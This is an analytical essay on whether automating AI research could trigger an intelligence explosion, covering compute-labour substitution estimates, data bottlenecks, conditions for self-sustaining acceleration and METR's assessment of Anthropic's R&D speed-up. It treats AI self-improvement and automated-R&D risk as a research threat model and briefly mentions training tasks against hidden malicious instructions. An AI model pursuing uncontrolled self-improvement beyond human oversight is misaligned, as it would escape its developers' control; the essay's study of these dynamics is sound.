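Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research directly. They looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The size of this response depends on σ:

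ln(*K*/*L*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

Here *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with a σ of 0 keeps its compute per employee the same. At a σ of 1 it uses ten times as much, and at a σ of 2 a hundred times as much. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

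They then repeated the analysis, replacing compute as the second input with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They defined this number as the company's research compute divided by the compute it used to train its models. This time they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without a matching increase in near-frontier experiments.

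The same purchases can lead to both results. Suppose a company's compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the company responds by using 100 times as much per employee. Measured in compute, σ is 2. Meanwhile, the company's largest training run grows 1,000-fold. A single near-frontier experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to wages (1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price), and the company can run only a tenth as many per employee. A hundredfold rise in price has caused only a tenfold fall in use, so σ measured in these experiments is 0.5.

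| | Input is compute | Input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in its price relative to wages | 10 times cheaper | 100 times more expensive |
| Change in the amount per employee | 100 times more | 10 times less |
| σ | 2 | 0.5 |

The right estimate therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. If results from small models reliably predict what will happen in large ones, a company can keep learning from small experiments as its largest models grow, and the first version is closer to the truth. The second is closer if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The evidence on whether results from small models carry over is mixed and varies by method, so σ may vary by method too.

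Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how much compute a company can save by extrapolating from smaller experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale are fully reliable, the company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments with the same compute. A constant factor doesn't affect their estimate of σ. But if AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments would grow even with a fixed stock of chips.

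The data are weak for both versions. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. They had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI's spending on experiments was far higher than that relative to final runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the ratio stayed the same every year, because the constant in the equation would absorb it, but a change in the ratio over time would affect them. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong, since they in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

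They report that several checks gave similar results. Most did, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ in the first version fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Because that is slightly below 1, labour and compute would be weak complements. With *a* at 0.5, the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first version. If compute were the right input, accounting for the size of a company's training runs shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changes it greatly. The second version could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in a later review. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also describe the evidence on compute as mixed and say it isn't clear whether experiments have to grow with the largest training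 runs. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Software that makes the same chips go further

Another criticism of any argument based on σ alone is that the production function describes research at a single moment, whereas in a runaway each discovery changes the inputs to the next round of research. Suppose better algorithms make all of a company's AI software twice as efficient. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given capability. If ρ is −0.4 and *a* is 0.5, doubling only the labour makes progress 1.4 times faster. Doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast, whatever the value of ρ. Research can therefore speed up even if labour and computing power are strong complements, provided that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

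A better training method can reduce the compute needed for the next AI experiment, whereas a better theory of yeast doesn't make a biologist's yeast grow faster. But efficiency in training models and in running them needn't improve at the same rate. A more efficient way of running finished models lets a company use more of them as researchers, but does little for an experiment that consists mainly of training.

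The argument also depends on the size of the experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that if only near-frontier experiments count, better algorithms don't let a company run more of them. Suppose a company's research compute is enough for ten runs the size of its largest. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, each run can produce a more capable model, but so can the largest run, and the company still has enough compute for only ten at the new frontier. It could stop making its largest model more capable for a while and run more experiments at the old level, but it would later have to find out whether the results held in a more capable model.

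*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in AI research. It notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves a full account of the role of compute to later work.

### Experiments on the experimenters

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, argued in 2025 that researchers had got most of what they could out of the existing data. They called for direct experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. If a group with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, compute would look like a weak bottleneck. A second experiment would systematically test how well methods from small training runs work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing this at frontier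 scale requires a training run that very few organisations can afford.

An experiment with human researchers would also cover only a narrow range of labour. AI agents would widen that range considerably, because a company can assign one agent or a thousand to the same problem and vary the compute for their experiments separately. The result would apply to agents with today's abilities but might not hold for better ones, which might waste fewer runs.

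Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for detailed figures on how much experimental compute they use in each area of research over time. The researchers found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems that do research. Without such data, outsiders can't tell how the balance between labour and experiments is changing as AI systems take over more of the work.

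## Where AI research depends on people and the physical world

Some AI research needs things that chips can't supply, such as recordings of people handling objects, people's opinions about which answer is better, or weeks of a volunteer's time. This is the AI research most like laboratory biology. The fourth premise fails for any research that can't go ahead without these inputs, however much thinking and computing power a company has.

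### Data for robots

A robot can learn to fold a towel from examples that pair video with the commands its motors received. The internet contains very few such examples. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data.

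The usual way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through every motion by remote control. An hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time. At one vendor's prices, listed in Robotics Center's *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?*, an arm, controls, two cameras and a computer cost roughly $6,000 to $73,000, before wages.

Companies can collect robot data faster by hiring more people. Scale AI gathered over 100,000 hours in a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the robotics start-up Generalist, describes 270,000 hours. Five months later, in April 2026, Generalist had over half a million hours, or about 57 years. At that pace it would need another 1,600 years to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years of data, but only about five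 if its total kept doubling every five or six months. Two figures from one company aren't enough to tell which is more realistic, and robots may not need that much data.

Generalist saves money by first training its model on recordings of people who wear cheap sensors as they work, without robots. It then adds about an hour of robot data for each task. On three tasks, including folding boxes, it reports an average success rate of 99 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for a model that skipped the first stage. These are the company's own results, and it says that other tasks fall short.

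Simulation is the other substitute. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a robot controller trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real ones. The team varied the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions so that the controller wouldn't depend on the details of one simulated world. In 120 real attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere, it succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time. A leading competing controller trained on over 10,000 hours of real data succeeded 39.2 per cent of the time.

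This is strong evidence that simulation can replace real data for some tasks. But the simulator could handle only rigid and hinged objects, so it could not simulate towels. A version for opening doors succeeded 77.7 per cent of the time in simulation but in only two of nine attempts on real doors, partly because of hardware faults. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five controllers trained only in simulation averaged a 25 per cent success rate on real placing, pouring and hanging tasks.

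Simulation is also unreliable for choosing between designs. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every controller did better in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but comparisons between controllers mostly carried over. A comparison carried over less well in *SimRetract* (2026), which describes a robot that takes over a surgical instrument from a surgeon. Removing the mask that marks the instrument in the camera image lowered performance by 6 points in simulation and 68 in reality. A team that had tested only in simulation might have dropped the mask as a minor detail.

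### Ratings, experts and users

Language models also depend on people. To collect preference ratings, a company shows people two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It can then train a second model to predict their choices and use the predictions to reward the language model.

| Input | What the company collects | What sets the time | Main cost | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
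| Preference ratings | Choices between two answers | Minutes per choice, with many people working at once | Wages | Ratings from another AI model |
| Expert-written tasks | Problems, worked solutions and ways to score an answer | The number of experts available | Expert pay | AI-written tasks, if a program can check the answers |
| Data from live users | What people ask for and what they do with the result | How long the behaviour takes to appear | Running a product, and faults that reach customers | Simulated users |

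Human ratings cost money but can be collected quickly. Suppose people prefer a new model's answers 52 per cent of the time. A company would need 2,500 comparisons for that lead over 50 per cent to equal two standard errors. At two minutes each, the comparisons would take about 83 hours of work, which a hundred people could finish in under an hour.

The supply of experts is harder to increase. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training tasks for several of them. Some of its tasks teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and writing those tasks requires people skilled at attacking AI systems. McIntyre says the number of such people available to hire is limited, and that rushing the work produces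 "slop".

A company can't always speed up the collection of data from live users, even with unlimited money. It can learn within minutes whether someone accepted a piece of code, but it has to wait for exams to learn whether pupils with an AI tutor do better in them.

### A trial that outlasted its models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one with access to the internet and the other with access to leading AI models as well. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself.

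In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the other group. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's summary, reports that the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture (69 against 55 per cent).

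Participants in the trial started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, and GPT-5 arrived in week seven. By the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, its results applied to an earlier generation of AI. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year (METR, 2026).

AI could have shortened some of this. The time from the first session to the paper was 237 days, including 58 days of sessions. If analysis and writing had been instant, it would have been about a quarter as long. AI could also have drafted the plans and the ethics application, but a committee would still have had to consider the application, and 153 people would still have had to sign up.

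The trial would still have taken eight weeks, because cells have to divide and participants have to learn at human speed. It was also meant to show what a beginner achieves in eight weeks, which a two-day trial can't do. Recruiting more people would make the answer more precise but wouldn't produce it sooner.

Tests on a screen are quicker than laboratory trials, but they don't measure how well people carry out a procedure by hand. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners computer-based biology problems that took up to 13 hours. Beginners with AI did better than those with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. Both results can be true, since a person can find the right procedure on a screen and still contaminate the dish. METR suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year to check what the faster tests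 predict, much as aircraft engineers use wind tunnels to calibrate their simulations.

### Whether AI can make its own data

Synthetic data could remove some of these delays. According to Transformer, it works well in mathematics and programming because checking an answer is easier than finding one. An AI system can write many problems, attempt them, and train on the answers that pass. In messier work, sceptics see a circular problem, because a model needs real data to learn how the work is done before it can produce realistic data of its own.

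Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that designing AI experiments, choosing research directions and running huge computing clusters all depend on experience that nobody has written down. A company could record its staff to capture this experience, but Reed expects that it would need months of recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would add up to years.

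Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that better AI researchers would invent methods that learn from far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that such learning is possible. Davidson also points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method that trained it, AlphaZero, mastered both games. A method developed on digital tasks might therefore work on physical ones too.

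The examples are weaker evidence than they look. AlphaZero's success at chess and Go doesn't show that a method will transfer to work without a clear score, because both games have exact rules for who won. The teenager has already spent more than fifteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do.

Recent results also depend on data from people or the physical world. According to Generalist's *Research Posts*, its newer model can pick up a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, but only after training on a vast stock of physical data. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, offers better evidence for language. Yang expanded small collections of documents into varied synthetic text, so that a model could learn their content more effectively. Another experiment still started from human data but got more out of a fixed amount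 of it. The model generated new text from that data and used it to improve its own basic training, without help from a stronger model.

AI systems might also supply the judgements. Claude Sonnet 5 helped correct Opus 4.8's behaviour, but it had a score to aim for. The evidence is weaker where no trusted score exists. The AI Scientist's automatic reviewer, for example, was much more lenient than human reviewers.

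Davidson accepts that data shortages may slow AI progress. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of explanations and programs written by people, but when AI invents a new technique, there would be no such material to learn from. Improving data also gets harder once AI surpasses the experts it used to copy. Davidson would be surprised if these effects more than doubled the length of a software-driven surge in AI progress, and argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating.

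That argument assumes that the slowdown stays about the same for each advance. Three successive advances that would otherwise take 8, 4 and 2 months would take 12, 6 and 3 if each took 50 per cent longer, and progress would still accelerate. If the slowdown instead doubled each time, so that the advances took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 12 months and progress would no longer accelerate. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

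### Two different questions about data

Much of this dispute becomes clearer when what AI needs in order to get better at AI research is separated from what it needs to get better at everything else.

| Input | Needed for better AI research? | Needed for better work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data | No, for research on software | Yes, for most physical work |
| Preference ratings | Little, where a program can score the result | Yes, where quality is a matter of taste |
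| Expert examples | Probably, for research judgement | Yes, in many separate fields |
| Data from live users | Yes, but the company's own researchers are the users | Yes, from customers and other firms |
| Human-subject trials | No | Yes, to learn how a product affects people |

Research judgement is the part of AI research for which good training data may be hard to get. AI companies are unusually well placed to collect examples of it, because they employ the experts and can record their work. But a recording of a researcher's choice doesn't show whether it was the best one. Davidson agrees that a lack of such data could significantly delay when AI matches human researchers. Davidson and Reed mostly disagree about what happens after that.

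If the company gets past this obstacle, so that only work outside AI research still needs data from people and the physical world, the self-improvement loop can continue. AI systems would keep finding better training methods and faster code through experiments they can run themselves, though they would still need chips. But the resulting system might design neural networks better than any person and still be unable to hang a mug on a rack reliably. The best controller in AffordSim succeeded at that task once in ten attempts.

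A narrower system could still be very powerful. Davidson expects a company to train it on related subjects such as mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, so it could be dangerous long before it was useful in a kitchen or a hospital.

AI could also catch up elsewhere. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in one job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. He guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the surge. That requires firms to share data that may be their main advantage over competitors, and staff to help train their own replacements. A better learning method would reduce the number of recordings needed, but it wouldn't shorten the time patients take to respond to a drug.

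## Research that improves its own researchers

The fifth premise of the case for fast automation is that AI research improves its own researchers, which natural science supposedly doesn't. In 1965, Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to explain what makes AI different by separating five levels of improvement: solutions to particular problems, such as a bridge; knowledge, such as how gravity works; methods of finding knowledge, such as science; the thinking that a brain does; and the process that built the brain. Scientists have made enormous progress on the first three, but they still think with brains that natural selection built. An AI system doing AI research could work on all five. Yudkowsky expected a leap in ability within weeks or hours.

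In 2013, Yudkowsky framed self-improvement as an economic question of how much extra ability a mind gets back when it invests its ability in improving itself. The return could be very small. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) compares designing machines with playing chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If a machine improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine with a score of a million would improve only twice as fast as one with a score of a thousand, and its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The post describes such diminishing returns as very plausible for machine design, though nobody knows whether they apply.

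### Tools that help to make better tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky begin their debate about intelligence explosions with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools make it better at making tools. Many real technologies work a little like this. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity points out that smiths used iron to make more and better iron, and that railways carried the materials for new railways. The essay calls this weak recursion. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its own successor. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

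| Product | How it helps to make its successor | What people and other equipment still do |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope | Shows smaller flaws in new lenses | Design the optics, grind and mount the lenses |
| Compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) | Translates the code of the next compiler | Decide what the new version should do, write it, fix its bugs |
| Chip-design software | Runs faster on the chips it helped to design | Choose the design, build the factory, make the chips |
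| AI model used for research | Writes code, runs experiments, analyses results | Set priorities, judge results, supply chips |

Suppose a team developing a new compiler spends 2 per cent of its time waiting for the old one to translate code. By Amdahl's law, even an instant compiler would make the team only about 2 per cent faster. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* notes that better chips run design software more efficiently, yet chips haven't improved at an uncontrolled rate.

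Biology has some of this feedback too. CRISPR, for example, makes further research faster, but it does one job, and improving it won't enable it to design the next experiment. A better AI model may take over work that the previous one couldn't do, so the share of research that AI does can grow with each generation. The fifth premise therefore describes a difference of degree, though potentially a very large one.

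### When progress keeps speeding up

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback has to be for progress to keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because, as METR (2026) explains, its many definitions cause confusion.

Their first model, based on work by the economist Charles Jones, has only human researchers, who increase algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Past discoveries can make new ones easier by providing better methods, or harder by using up the easy ideas. The model represents the net effect with an elasticity, the percentage by which each year's new progress rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. With a fixed number of researchers, the result depends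 on whether this elasticity is above or below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found values well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put the value below 1 when they leave out help from AI.

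The second model adds that help. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. To get the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of its steps. They then add the effect of past discoveries, and progress keeps accelerating if the total is above 1:

*s* + *m* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *s* is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, and *m* is the effect of research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The response of research effort to AI capabilities is *e*, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency is *c*. If *s* is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − *s* gives

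*r* × *e* × *c* > 1, where *r* = *m*/(1 − *s*)

The first factor, *r*, is the returns to research. It is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises in the long run when research effort rises by 1 per cent.

Suppose the product is 0.5 and someone discovers a method that makes algorithms 10 per cent more efficient. The better AI systems eventually find another 5 per cent, those systems find 2.5 per cent, and so on, until the gains level off at a total of about 20 per cent. If the product is 1.2, the gains grow with each round, from 10 per cent to 12 per cent, then to 14.4 per cent, and so on.

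Full automation doesn't guarantee a product above 1. If a company handed all its research to AI systems, and each generation was 10 per cent better at research but the next improvement was 20 per cent harder to find, progress would slow down. The product could still exceed 1 while people do some of the work, if better AI systems speed up the rest enough.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

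Cunningham and colleagues estimate the factors using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while staff and compute at the leading companies also roughly tripled. To estimate how much capabilities improve with algorithmic efficiency, they compare models trained with different amounts of compute. Tripling the compute adds about 7 points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

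On these figures, a year of progress at the current pace adds about 7 points through better algorithms. To keep up that pace without more staff or chips, those 7 points alone would have to triple research effort. Each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 17 per cent, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of how much each point raises productivity, so they made a rough estimate. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out at about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

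This estimate is probably too favorable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's own work, and research needs compute for experiments too. The survey and the score concern different models.

However, 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, while the condition depends on the value of the next point. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the value of a point is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

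The same paper suggests another way to estimate how research responds to AI capabilities, which shows how a fully automated company could fall short of the threshold. Older studies imply that one more ECI point has roughly the same effect as adding 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers of the same quality. The effect on research as a whole also depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If the figure is 30 per cent, a company would have to spend more than half its research budget on them to reach the threshold. If it is 15 per cent, even the entire budget would be slightly too little. An automated company would save on salaries but still have to pay for experiments. The studies date from 2023 and cover different tasks and models, so the exact shares mean little.

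### Why Naam's estimate is more pessimistic

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of 15 and 9 per cent imply less than twice as strong. Much of this gap could come from how one converts a productivity survey into a research gain. The table varies the inputs that Cunningham and colleagues used. Two rows assume that labour accounts for a third of research, in line with an estimate they cite for salaries, and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1.

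| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 15% | 9% | Nearly 2 times |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 3.5 times |
| Fourfold gain, but only in labour | 15% | 3% | 5 times |
| Twofold gain, only in labour | 15% | 1.4% | 11 times |
| Original survey figure, but algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | Already strong enough |

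The third and fourth rows roughly cover Naam's range. The 9 per cent estimate deliberately uses a generous survey figure, so someone who accepts the same condition but uses a less generous figure will get a much weaker loop.

The last row shows that the calibration is also fragile in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of building a model. If research effort still only triples, the returns to research double and the threshold falls below 9 per cent. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would imply lower returns and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano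 and Alex Imas estimated a separate economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Naam also doubts that benchmark scores measure usefulness in research well. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, its models reached 80 per cent success without human help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. A rule of thumb based on the ECI predicts about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's coding tasks. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. A model that often needs help can also still save a researcher a lot of time, so these results are better evidence of autonomy than of speed. But if benchmarks exaggerate how much models have improved at research, an extra ECI point adds less to research than the scores suggest.

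### Better algorithms without broader ability

For the loop to work, AI systems only have to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Their condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating includes only the narrow ones. Broad capabilities could lag behind if they depend on data that the company doesn't have.

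In practice, the two overlap. Methods that make AI systems better at optimising algorithms would probably also help with mathematics and software in general, where results are easy to check. A narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would improve its broad capabilities.

Broad capabilities can help fund further research. If customers pay more for a better model, the company can buy more chips and data to develop the next one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within AI companies. Progress could therefore accelerate even if better algorithms alone couldn't sustain the acceleration. But they expect this feedback loop to be slower because it depends on customers and chip suppliers.

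Even the narrow loop may produce only a temporary acceleration, because AI is likely to help with some algorithms more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI systems can improve only the second. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. Once the process is ten times as efficient, it uses only 5 units, and a further 1 per cent improvement adds about 0.09 per cent. To keep progress accelerating, AI systems would then have to improve the first process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains in work that is easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

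In one experiment, METR compared agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model. According to interviews with contributors, each 1 per cent of extra speed cost roughly $2,500 when people did the work. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress more or less stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, though they fit the pattern of agents quickly using up the easy ideas.

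Some algorithms may also need more training compute before they help at all. In an extreme version of the model, better algorithms stop improving capabilities beyond a limit set by the available compute. An automated company could then discover excellent methods and still have to wait for new chips to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute kept growing, and that a company with a fixed supply could instead direct its AI systems to look for methods that work well in small training runs.

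### Losses at each pass

Lambert expects the loop to lose strength as it runs. He calls this "lossy self-improvement" and describes three sources of loss.

- Research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a small model's error. The best researchers combine many ideas without making the model worse at something else. Lambert thinks that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also recalls earlier hype about automated searches for network designs, which never changed his own work.
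- Extra agents add less and less. Copies of similar models tend to try similar solutions, and people have to supervise them. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day.
- People compete for resources. Managers still decide which projects get chips, and won't leave billions of dollars' worth of compute entirely to AI systems. Lambert considers this a minor source of delay.

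He therefore expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight.

In Burtsev's model, a self-improving research loop can lose much of each gain and still accelerate. Suppose one more unit of capability would make research 30 per cent more productive if none of the gain were lost, but half is lost because results fail evaluation or never reach the next model. The loop still accelerates if that unit of progress makes further progress only 10 per cent harder. Burtsev divides the remaining 15 per cent gain by the 10 per cent increase in difficulty to get what he calls a reproduction number, here 1.5. If the number is above 1, each round produces more than the last, just as an epidemic can grow even though most contacts don't spread the infection.

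This reply works if the loss stays constant. Lambert worries that the loss grows as a company adds compute and agents, and a growing loss could eventually push the reproduction number below 1. Burtsev's model allows for this, since human review can become a bottleneck. In the model, acceleration can also end when an approach runs out of good ideas, until a new discovery opens up more. Fast progress alone doesn't settle the dispute, because more chips or staff can speed up research without raising the reproduction number.

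The time each round takes also limits how fast gains can build up. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a fixed six-month cycle, an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, however much compute the company adds. The earlier table's row for an elasticity of 1.5 leaves out this delay. If the doublings in that row kept shortening at the same rate, infinitely many would fit into 41 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth is impossible unless the time for each round shrinks rapidly towards zero, though progress could still be faster than exponential if it didn't.

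Burtsev also points out that a loop can accelerate research across the industry even if it is too weak to do so within any one company. Suppose each of two companies gets back 0.7 of a gain from its own research and another 0.4 from the other company's published methods, software and former staff. Neither would accelerate on its own, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Secrecy would weaken this shared loop, though people who change jobs would still take some of their knowledge with them.

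## The speed-up measured inside AI companies

AI companies now use AI in most of their research, so their records should show whether progress speeds up as much as the researchers do, as in mathematics, or whether faster researchers mostly wait for experiments, as in drug development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of such records.

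### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

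METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that progress on benchmarks over the past year roughly equalled that of the previous two years.

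The result depends on which models METR counts and how it analyses their scores.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
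| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The third and fourth rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic was partly catching up, and a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals already use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison.

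The unreleased models make it harder to argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue this from the public models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, but three models over a few months are still a short record.

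### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about parts of it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

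Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have wanted its AI research to look fast, but its earlier statements don't fit that suspicion well. METR concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

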